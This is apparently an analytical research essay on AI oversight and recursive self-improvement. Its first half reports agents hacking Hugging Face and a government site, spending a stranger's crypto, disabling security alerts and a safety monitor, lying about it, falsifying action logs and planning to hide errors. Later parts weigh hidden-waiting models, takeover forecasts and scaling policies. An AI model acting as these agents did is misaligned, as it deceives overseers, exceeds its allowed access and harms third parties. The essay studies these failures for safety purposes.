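OpenAI noticed the breach in August, while searching for past misconduct, and told the government on September 10, twelve weeks after the breach happened. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company sent this news to a public mailbox for security reports. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Its only comment on the agent's conduct was that its models had been looking for answers and "took actions we did not intend".

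By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by AI models, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, a model bypassed a government website's controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automatic grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, so training may have encouraged the behavior. In another, a model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet in June after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September.

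Some cases involved concealment. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself notes for later use, with instructions to hide errors from users and invent missing data, according to Martin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (2026).

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) explains that a researcher had told the agent not to post in the company's Slack while searching it for material. The agent first concluded that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and a second agent working for it agreed. The first agent then reversed that decision and ordered the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording but no longer alerted anyone.

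In the other case, which OpenAI dates to October 6, a GPT-6 Astra agent was copying part of one program into another. It removed a safety monitor to match the original, although another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

OpenAI disclosed both cases on October 20 and didn't give either its highest severity rating. Neither run stopped automatically. The public accounts mention no harm beyond the lost monitoring. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

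The company plans to use paired tests, among other methods, to find out whether its models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade monitoring in particular. One such test could give agents two similar jobs, one where a monitor is in the way and one where an equally inconvenient piece of ordinary software is. Agents that removed both equally often would look careless, while agents that mostly removed the monitor would look evasive.

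### The small failures came first

The order of events supports Barak's expectation that misconduct will become obvious long before it threatens everyone. Agents attacked Hugging Face nine weeks after one agent tried and failed to get online, and their misconduct grew more serious in between. OpenAI's 19 published cases were all survivable, and most date from May or June, before the attack.

The failures also seem to have grown with the models' abilities. Ellis (2026) reported in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that OpenAI's monitor had checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and raised no alerts at the highest level. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

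Counts of incidents are weaker evidence of growth, because OpenAI searched its records much harder after July. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI warned against using its reports to estimate how often models misbehave. The monitoring that Ellis describes covered coding work, but no such monitor was running on the test that the Hugging Face agents were taking.

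Other companies' models have failed in similar ways. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on its tests 7.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% of the time. Anthropic disclosed that Claude attacked real systems during a hacking exercise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* explains that Claude had been wrongly told there was no internet access, so it treated the systems as part of the exercise. A loyal AI could make that mistake too, although Claude flagged a problem while reasoning and then went on.

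### Persistence or strategy

Most of these agents misbehaved carelessly and for small gains, so catching them reveals little about an AI that would wait patiently for a bigger opportunity. Attacking a well-known company to pass a test would be a terrible decision for an AI that hoped to gain power later. The attack drew worldwide attention and led OpenAI to lock away the model's weights. It is therefore some evidence that this model wasn't waiting for a better chance, or that it was bad at waiting.

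The agents' written reasoning, in which they discussed their cheating openly, supports the same conclusion. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title as METR's report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents refused to join in, and one called the attack clearly unethical.

But parts of the record look more strategic. OpenAI says some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Agents also researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and METR found small, successful trials of this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but an AI could use the same skill against human overseers. GPT-5.6 Sol's notes about hiding mistakes directly concerned human users.

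Over-persistence explains the evidence better than a long-term plan does, since nearly everything the agents did served a test or a task. But an agent that treats every refusal as an obstacle could still do enormous damage if it had enough power, even without a secret goal. Gradual trust should work comparatively well against such an agent, because the agent wouldn't wait to misbehave until it had enough power to succeed.

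### What people did with the warnings

An early failure helps only if developers deal with its cause before taking the next step. OpenAI's staff had three good opportunities to do this before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, a team saw agents using the message board and the internet but didn't set off a wider response. In June, the staff on call linked an alert to the right test and advised that the test could continue. In July, staff repaired the server and restarted the tests, but the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed the security weaknesses they knew of but didn't address the agents' habits, and the agents got back online within about a day.

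Even when a small failure comes first, people may discover it too late for it to serve as a warning. The Medicare breach happened three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI didn't find out about the breach until a month after the attack.

OpenAI responded much more strongly after July 19. It stopped the test, shut down the research model and paused some training of its newest models. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI already had software that looked for misconduct in agents' reasoning, and it estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

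OpenAI had handled another model better. A day before admitting responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it published its account of the long-running model that it had taken offline and later restored with limited access. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that staff first replayed the situations in which that model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught far more of the misconduct, and OpenAI rated what they missed as low in severity. The contrast suggests that the outcome of a failure depends heavily on whether someone who understands it and can stop the work finds out about it.

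OpenAI's response to the October monitoring cases was narrower. It told its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to shut down work that lacks adequate monitoring. The measures that Help Net Security lists don't include restricting either model.

Outsiders can't respond to failures they haven't heard about. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German coding wiki, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks and said it hadn't disclosed it because it was similar to cases the company had already shared. But repeated failures of the same kind are useful evidence because they show whether the last fix worked.

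### If capable AIs were already waiting

Suppose some of today's most capable models were hiding their aims until they could win. Weaker or more impulsive models would still cause incidents like those of 2026. Developers would train against the misconduct they saw and add monitors, and the number of incidents would fall. The models hiding their aims would do good work and pass their reviews, so the record would look very much like that of a company whose models were becoming more loyal.

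In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's written reasoning also reveals substantially less about possible misconduct. Astra may well be better behaved, but the lower count isn't enough to establish that, because monitors may also be catching a smaller share of its misconduct.

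A clean record can make it more likely that a model is waiting for a chance to misbehave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overseers think a new model is 70% likely to be loyal, 25% likely to be careless and 5% likely to be waiting. A careless model has a 20% chance of getting through three months without a visible incident. A loyal one has a 90% chance, because it makes honest mistakes, and a waiting one has a 99% chance, because it takes more care to avoid suspicion. After three months without a visible incident, the probability that the model is waiting rises from 5% to about 7%.

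| The model is | At first | After three clean months | After a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 70% | 86% | 90% |
| Careless | 25% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| Waiting | 5% | 7% | 9% |

The overseers are right to trust the model more after a clean year, because it almost certainly isn't careless. But the chance that it is waiting to misbehave has nearly doubled, and more clean years would raise that chance further, as long as a waiting model remained more careful than a trustworthy one.

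Reading a model's reasoning could reveal plans that its actions don't, and METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR analyzed only those that had taken part in the message board. It would have missed an agent that kept away from the board to avoid attention.

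## Forecasts of step size once AI builds AI

OpenAI's staff had weeks of warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. They may have less time with later models, because AI systems are beginning to do the research that produces their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could make each step up in power larger even if AI's past progress had been smooth.

If AI doubles the pace of research and a company still decides every three months how much to trust its AI, each step contains six months of progress at the old rate. Deciding more often keeps the steps small but leaves less time to study each model.

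Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how this could compound. A better model does more of the research, so its successor arrives sooner and speeds up the model after that. Suppose a company needs four months to produce a model, and each model cuts the time for the next by a quarter. The ninth model would take about 12 days, so a two-week safety evaluation would end after the model it covers had helped to build a successor.

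### Christiano's definition and Yudkowsky's objection

Researchers were debating this stage before language models could reliably write a coherent page. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be dramatic by this definition, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy grows at about 3%.

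Christiano reasoned that because many people want to build profitable AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse but already very useful system before anyone has one that can transform the world in a year. He was fairly hopeful about learning from weaker systems, because people would see AI changing the world well before it could overpower them, researchers could try out safety methods on real systems, and governments would have time to react.

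Yudkowsky, who debated this with Christiano at length in 2021, doubted that the economy would show such warning signs. Regulations might keep AI out of house-building and medicine, for example, so economic output could look ordinary until AI was strong enough to ignore the regulations. He also thought a key improvement could have abrupt effects, as when fairly modest changes to ape brains led to a species that reached the Moon. And he expected lessons from weak systems to fail just when they were needed.

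Christiano and Yudkowsky made one forecast that can now be checked. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two, and it is evidence about how fast AI improves rather than whether it skips levels.

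Christiano's definition also has a weakness as a guide to step size, because it tracks what AI contributes to the economy. A company could make its AI vastly more powerful over several generations of models, but if it used them only for its own research, world output would barely change.

### A feedback loop simple enough to follow by hand

In the 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson considered what would happen once AI could do all the work of human AI researchers. The chips used to train such an AI could also run copies of it. In his example, the chips can run the model 40 million times a second, and each run produces roughly one token. Even if the AI needed a thousand runs to match one second of human thought, the company would have the equivalent of 40,000 researchers working around the clock, compared with the hundreds that AI companies had at the time.

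Davidson illustrates the feedback loop with a single AI researcher that takes three months to write three papers. Its discoveries let the company run twice as many copies on the same chips, so two AI researchers work on the next doubling. That doubling takes four papers because the easy improvements are gone, but two researchers can write four papers in two months, so progress speeds up. If the second doubling took eight papers instead, it would take four months and progress would slow down.

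The main uncertain parameter is how much harder each doubling is than the one before. The table extends Davidson's example by assuming difficulty keeps growing at the same rate.

| Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 times | 3 months | 2 months | 1.3 months | 0.9 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
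| 2.67 times | 3 months | 4 months | 5.3 months | 7.1 months |

In the top row, the doubling times add up to no more than nine months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, that means infinite progress by month nine. Physical limits would stop it earlier, but overseers would already have trouble in the first few months. A company that checks its AI every three months would see one doubling before its first check and about 1.7 more before its second. The arithmetic sets no limit on the number of doublings between the second check and the third.

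Evidence about the true value is limited. Davidson cites work by Epoch AI on image-recognition software, where each doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the last. That would put progress just above the threshold for acceleration. He warns that the data are very noisy and that image recognition may be a poor guide to the software behind a general AI.

Davidson thinks software progress could plausibly become ten times as fast, though he doesn't predict a particular speed. He compares a tenfold speedup to going from GPT-2 to almost GPT-4 in one year, except that the starting point would be an AI that can already do the work of the best researchers.

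### Progress per model generation

If AI fits ten years of progress into one, the size of each step still depends on how often a company trains a new model. Davidson used Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms had been cutting the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The table applies that rate to different intervals between models. Each figure is the gain in efficiency from one model to the next, excluding any gain from extra chips.

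| Pace of software progress | New model every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Twice as fast | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Ten times as fast | 100 times | 10 times | 2.2 times |

If the pace of progress doubles, a company can manage by halving the time between releases, which keeps each step the same size. To do the same at ten times the pace, a company that used to release a model every three months would have to release and judge one every nine days.

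Long training runs can make this worse by making each step larger. Critics of the fast scenario point out that a company has to retrain its models to benefit from many new ideas, which takes months. Davidson agrees that this would slow progress. But during a three-month run, AI researchers would keep finding improvements, and the next run would include all of them at once.

Companies would also have a reason to shorten the runs. In Davidson's example, software has become 10,000 times as efficient, and a company can either train for three months and get the full benefit or train for one month and get a third of it. A third is still a gain of more than 3,000 times, so the company loses little by hurrying. It could also improve its scaffolding and give existing models further training, both of which take much less time. These options are better for overseers than a long run because the gains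 arrive in smaller portions, provided that someone treats each portion as a new step.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to revise their views within days. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made the largest published revision. It forecasts when what it calls a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

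In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that point to come in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

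The new dates depend heavily on how much of Anthropic's faster progress AI caused. METR guessed about 80%. If Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A speed-up of 1.7 puts the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But METR's range for the overall speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3, and with the same 80% share, the speed-up from AI alone would run from 1.2 to 2.6.

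Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
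| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use data about one company, and some use its employees' impressions of their own productivity. The February date also moves later when the group requires its model to match a second estimate, that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is alarming, but two uncertain estimates are a weak basis for fitting a curve.

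The group's record of revisions is also a reason for caution. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, partly because the group assumed that AI would help less with research early on. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update barely changed the dates, but they changed again in November. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, and the group deserves credit for publishing its misses. Still, anyone planning safety tests around 2027 should be ready for the date to move again, in either direction.

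These forecast dates also have implications for step size. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in July 2027 and AI that could do all white-collar work followed by December, a company that reviewed its models' power every three months would have one or two reviews in between. It would have to decide from those reviews whether to trust systems better than top experts at nearly everything.

### Christiano in November 2026

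Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a high risk of AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world, and that a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one facing the US military. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50%. He stresses that no statistical model supports such numbers. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself in his three November lectures.

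Paul Christiano gave more figures on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which thezvi (2026) covers in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down. He puts the risk of losing control in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies go at full speed. These figures are roughly consistent, since a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, followed by a 50% chance of losing control, would give a risk of about 17%.

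He changed his mind about speed because of how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and because of news from METR and Anthropic. He reads that news as a rough doubling of the pace, even after accounting for diminishing returns and limits on computing. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms for the most advanced models until their security and alignment methods are ready. He worries that stopping later could be harder than stopping now, because a company that had already built a very powerful system might have it stolen.

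Whether Christiano still expects continuous progress depends on what "continuous" means. By his 2018 economic test, his one-in-three scenario is probably a fast takeoff. If world output grew about 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow about 37% a year for the next two years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy doubled within a year or so, no four-year doubling would come first. If businesses and governments adopted AI slowly, the economy might still pass his test, but AI able to overthrow a government would exist the whole time.

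His view looks much less changed in the sense that matters for gradual trust. He describes a path with intermediate levels, in which automation speeds up research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further, and developers lose control somewhere along the way. He also treats recent incidents as the kind of warning that a continuous view predicts. He says the attack on Hugging Face went almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't regard humans as obstacles and had no ambition to seize power more widely. But he now expects people to have less time at each level. He thinks ten years of progress could fit into one, and he admits that AI has moved much faster than he predicted.

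Mowshowitz thinks many people will reject the next part of Christiano's argument, that a similar incident with a far stronger model could escalate beyond recovery. They might argue, for instance, that the AI could stop once it got the score it was aiming for, or that people could notice in time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that even among people who fear an AI takeover, the idea that AI could overthrow a government within six months is an outlier, and most think such dangers are more likely a few years off. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

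### Doubts about the feedback loop

The economist Tom Cunningham works at METR, but his team's calculation from September is less alarming than the November forecasts. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would keep accelerating with no extra people or computing. Let $a$ be the percentage change in the pace of new discoveries when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient, with AI's abilities held fixed. Let $b$ be the percentage gain in AI's abilities from the same 1%, and $c$ the percentage change in the pace of discoveries when those abilities rise by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

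$$a + b \times c > 1.$$

With invented values of 0.5 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 0.8 for $c$, the total is 0.9, and progress gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and $c$ rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Davidson's example with the papers is a special case of this condition. In older industries, from farming to computer chips, $a$ alone is well below 1, which is why steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

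By Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, progress would accelerate by itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research four times as productive, while a 9% gain would make it about 2.4 times as productive. But they also find that the gain has been rising, and they don't rule out its reaching 15% soon.

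METR's November report suggests that 9% may already be out of date. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that each rise in AI's abilities has added much more research labor than he had thought. He has changed his mind much less about whether extra labor can overcome a shortage of computing for experiments. The doubling at Anthropic counts against the extreme view that extra labor barely helps without faster growth in computing, but not against the more moderate view that computing limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.

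If half of all research time goes to waiting for experiments, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. A tenfold speedup would require cutting the wait to at most a tenth of the original research time. AI could shorten the wait by catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping hopeless runs early and learning more from each result, but nobody knows by how much. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers couldn't discover them without more chips. Davidson thinks the evidence could still go either way and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project.

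For overseers, the limit on how much AI can speed up research matters more than whether progress counts as an explosion. If the limit is threefold, monthly decisions would keep steps as small as quarterly decisions used to. If it is tenfold, even with decisions every two weeks, each step could contain nearly five months of progress at the old rate.

Barak's doubts about Sable, the fictional AI that becomes dangerous in 16 hours, were also based on hardware. If Sable's main training took three months, 16 more hours on the same chips would add less than 1% to the computing. Software would have to become about 135 times as efficient for those 16 hours to match the first three months. At the historical rate of improvement, that would take more than five years, so Barak's argument is strong against an overnight leap with today's methods. If software improved ten times as fast, it would take a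 little over six months, and his argument would hold only for that long.

AI might also get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish such narrow abilities from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Naam thinks the forecasters have confused the two. He points out that the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would suggest. If he is right, a large step on a benchmark may be a much smaller step in power. An AI that excelled only at research could still be dangerous, though, because AI research requires much of the same programming skill as hacking.

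### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and institutions, rather than inventors, will determine how fast AI gains power. After a method exists, someone has to turn it into products, and then organizations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the main benefits of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They think AI's power would grow over decades even if its capability jumped, since nobody would give it broad access at once.

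Scott Alexander takes this seriously but expects a shorter delay. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. He gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to, and a 25% chance that this will take less than three. He doesn't know whether recursive self-improvement would stall for lack of computing power or "go vertical", and he doubts that anyone else does.

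Slow adoption would help gradual trust a great deal in hospitals, banks and government offices, where people could decide on each new permission separately and have time to watch the results. It would help much less inside AI companies, whose researchers are among the first to use each new model and already let it write code and run experiments on company computers. An AI there could keep gaining capability and access for months before a cautious hospital finished its first trial.

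## Rules that limit the size or speed of steps

A rule about step size therefore has to work inside AI companies, before customers see a new model. Since 2023, companies have tried to put a number on the step using measures such as multiples of computing power, waiting periods, and scores that no model may exceed until people can monitor it better.

### Re-testing at multiples of effective compute

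Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) was an early and detailed attempt to limit steps up in AI power. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, similar to the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs, and promised to pause training whenever a model was about to reach a level whose precautions weren't ready.

Serious tests take time, so a model could pass a dangerous level between two of them. To limit how much a model could grow between tests, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the computing a company would have needed to train the model without any improvements in technique. If a company uses three times as much computing and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic also promised to test every three months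 to catch gains from further training and tools.

Anthropic also designed its tests to give an early warning, with a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests give a warning from 100 units upward. In the worst case, staff test the model at 99 units, find nothing, and test again at 396, after a fourfold increase. The warning then comes while the model is still about a third below the dangerous level, and training can continue for a while as staff finish their work. With a threefold buffer, the warning would start at 200 units, and staff might test at 199 and next at 796, when the model was already dangerous. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the interval between tests.

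If a warning came before the precautions were ready, Anthropic would stop training and work out whether it had set the tests too cautiously. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights, and senior leaders would consider deleting them.

Three months later, OpenAI chose a shorter interval in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), promising to evaluate its models at every doubling of effective compute during training. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz quotes this promise and worries that OpenAI might fail to anticipate what is coming in exactly the cases where something discontinuous happens. Google DeepMind also adopted re-testing at multiples of effective compute in its 2024 framework.

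Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute by how well a model predicts text, a measure that misses most gains from later training. Epoch AI estimated that the training that taught models to reason improved them about as much as a tenfold increase in computing, which is larger than either Anthropic's interval or its buffer. The tests held every three months might have caught such a jump, but only after it happened.

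### What the companies kept

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons: the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness, and the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The first reason is good, but the second is weaker, because a company that doesn't know how large a buffer it needs has a reason to keep a generous one.

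Anthropic kept the fourfold multiple longer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required a full assessment after a fourfold gain in effective compute or after six months of further training and similar improvements. Anthropic counted those improvements in months because it had no better way to measure them.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July has no compute multiple. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It publishes a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

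At the current pace, effective compute could grow a lot in six months. Anthropic illustrates ordinary progress with a ninefold rise in effective compute per year, and progress at twice that rate with an 81-fold rise. Over six months, that would mean threefold growth at the ordinary rate and ninefold growth at the doubled rate. Ninefold growth would exceed both the old interval and the old buffer, and METR has found that Anthropic is probably moving about twice as fast as it used to.

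The current policy includes a threshold for speed. Anthropic would count AI research as dramatically accelerated if progress became twice as fast as the best sustained rate achieved without much help from AI, AI plausibly caused much of the doubling, and further acceleration looked likely. Crossing this threshold would not automatically stop development, but Anthropic plans to respond with fuller records of its AI development, systematic checks of Claude's behavior and outside review of its Risk Reports. Requiring AI to be a plausible cause makes sense for a warning of recursive self-improvement, but is poorly suited to limiting step size. If extra chips alone doubled the pace, each six-month step would be just as large as if AI had caused the doubling, yet the threshold would not be crossed.

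OpenAI also relies heavily on judgment. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and another on its safeguards.

### Amodei's waiting period

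On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring companies that finish a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI models from building their successors, and those successors from building theirs, with no human intervention or understanding. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

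Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version. It has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The wait delays each step but does not limit its size. Suppose one new model scores 5 points above its predecessor on an index of general ability, and another scores 30 points above. After 60 days, the company can put either model to work on all its research, even though the second step is six times as large. Overseers have had two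 months to test the stronger model, but they have never seen a model with an ability level between it and its predecessor.

A wait doesn't necessarily space the steps out, either. If a company finishes a model every month and each has its own two-month wait, a new model still enters the research program every month. Progress slows because researchers have to work with an older model, so the slowdown depends on how much worse that model is. The table assumes that time horizons keep growing smoothly at METR's estimate of tenfold a year.

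| Wait | Time horizon of the best model allowed to do research, compared with the newest | Most generations per year, if each must finish its wait before helping to build the next |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% | 26 |
| 60 days | 68% | 6 |
| 90 days | 57% | 4 |
| 9 months | 18% | 1.3 |

The nine-month version, an idea from the AI Futures Project, would slow the feedback loop far more than the others, but even it doesn't limit how much better each generation can be.

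### How much time the delays buy

Lifland estimates how long these measures would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher and of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Superhuman AI researcher | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
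| 60-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the second row are for the whole proposed range of 60 to 90 days. They are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The six-week delay in pretraining has a much smaller effect. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the run that starts in January can include six more weeks of ideas, which could make the next model a slightly larger step than if the run had started in November. But Anthropic wanted the time mainly for security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those could be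 worth more than the two or three days gained.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from an AI that Anthropic can't stop. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days of delay. Häggström is a harsher critic than Gould and Bostock, but his figure is more than twice theirs, partly because he assumes for the sake of argument that all progress stops during each wait.

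Fourteen days is also a short time for finding problems. An outside evaluation usually takes at least a week or two, and OpenAI didn't discover its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal until about two months later. A 60-day wait would give overseers a better chance of noticing a problem like that before the model helped build another model.

A longer wait could also make patience less attractive to a disloyal AI. With a 20% monthly risk of replacement, as in the earlier example, an increase in power that is a month away is worth waiting for if it multiplies the AI's chance of success by more than 1.25. If a 60-day wait means the increase is three months away instead, it would have to multiply the chance by more than about 1.95. The AI might then act early, when it would probably fail. This benefit disappears if the AI cares as much about its successors' victory as its own.

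Lifland welcomes the wait but would make it longer. He prefers caps on how much computing power companies may use for AI research, which would slow the research itself. He also thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research while the United States tries to negotiate a deal with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he supports blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

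### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI has proposed two principles for the whole industry. One would limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. This limit could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. The other would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favors basing these thresholds on log-perplexity, alongside other evaluations. It wants the first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor models, since more capable models have become harder to monitor.

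Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, suggests that developers commit to staying within a common limit until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up.

The advantage of this kind of rule over a wait is that it holds models at a chosen level for as long as the safety work takes. But neither proposal includes a number for the first limit, and choosing one is hard because nobody knows the lowest possible score. Suppose developers start from 0.76, the score of OpenAI's mathematics model, and want to allow a fifth of the remaining improvement. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, the limit should be about 0.73. If it is 0.30, the limit should be about 0.67,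 which is past the range where Pachocki expects new and unknown abilities.

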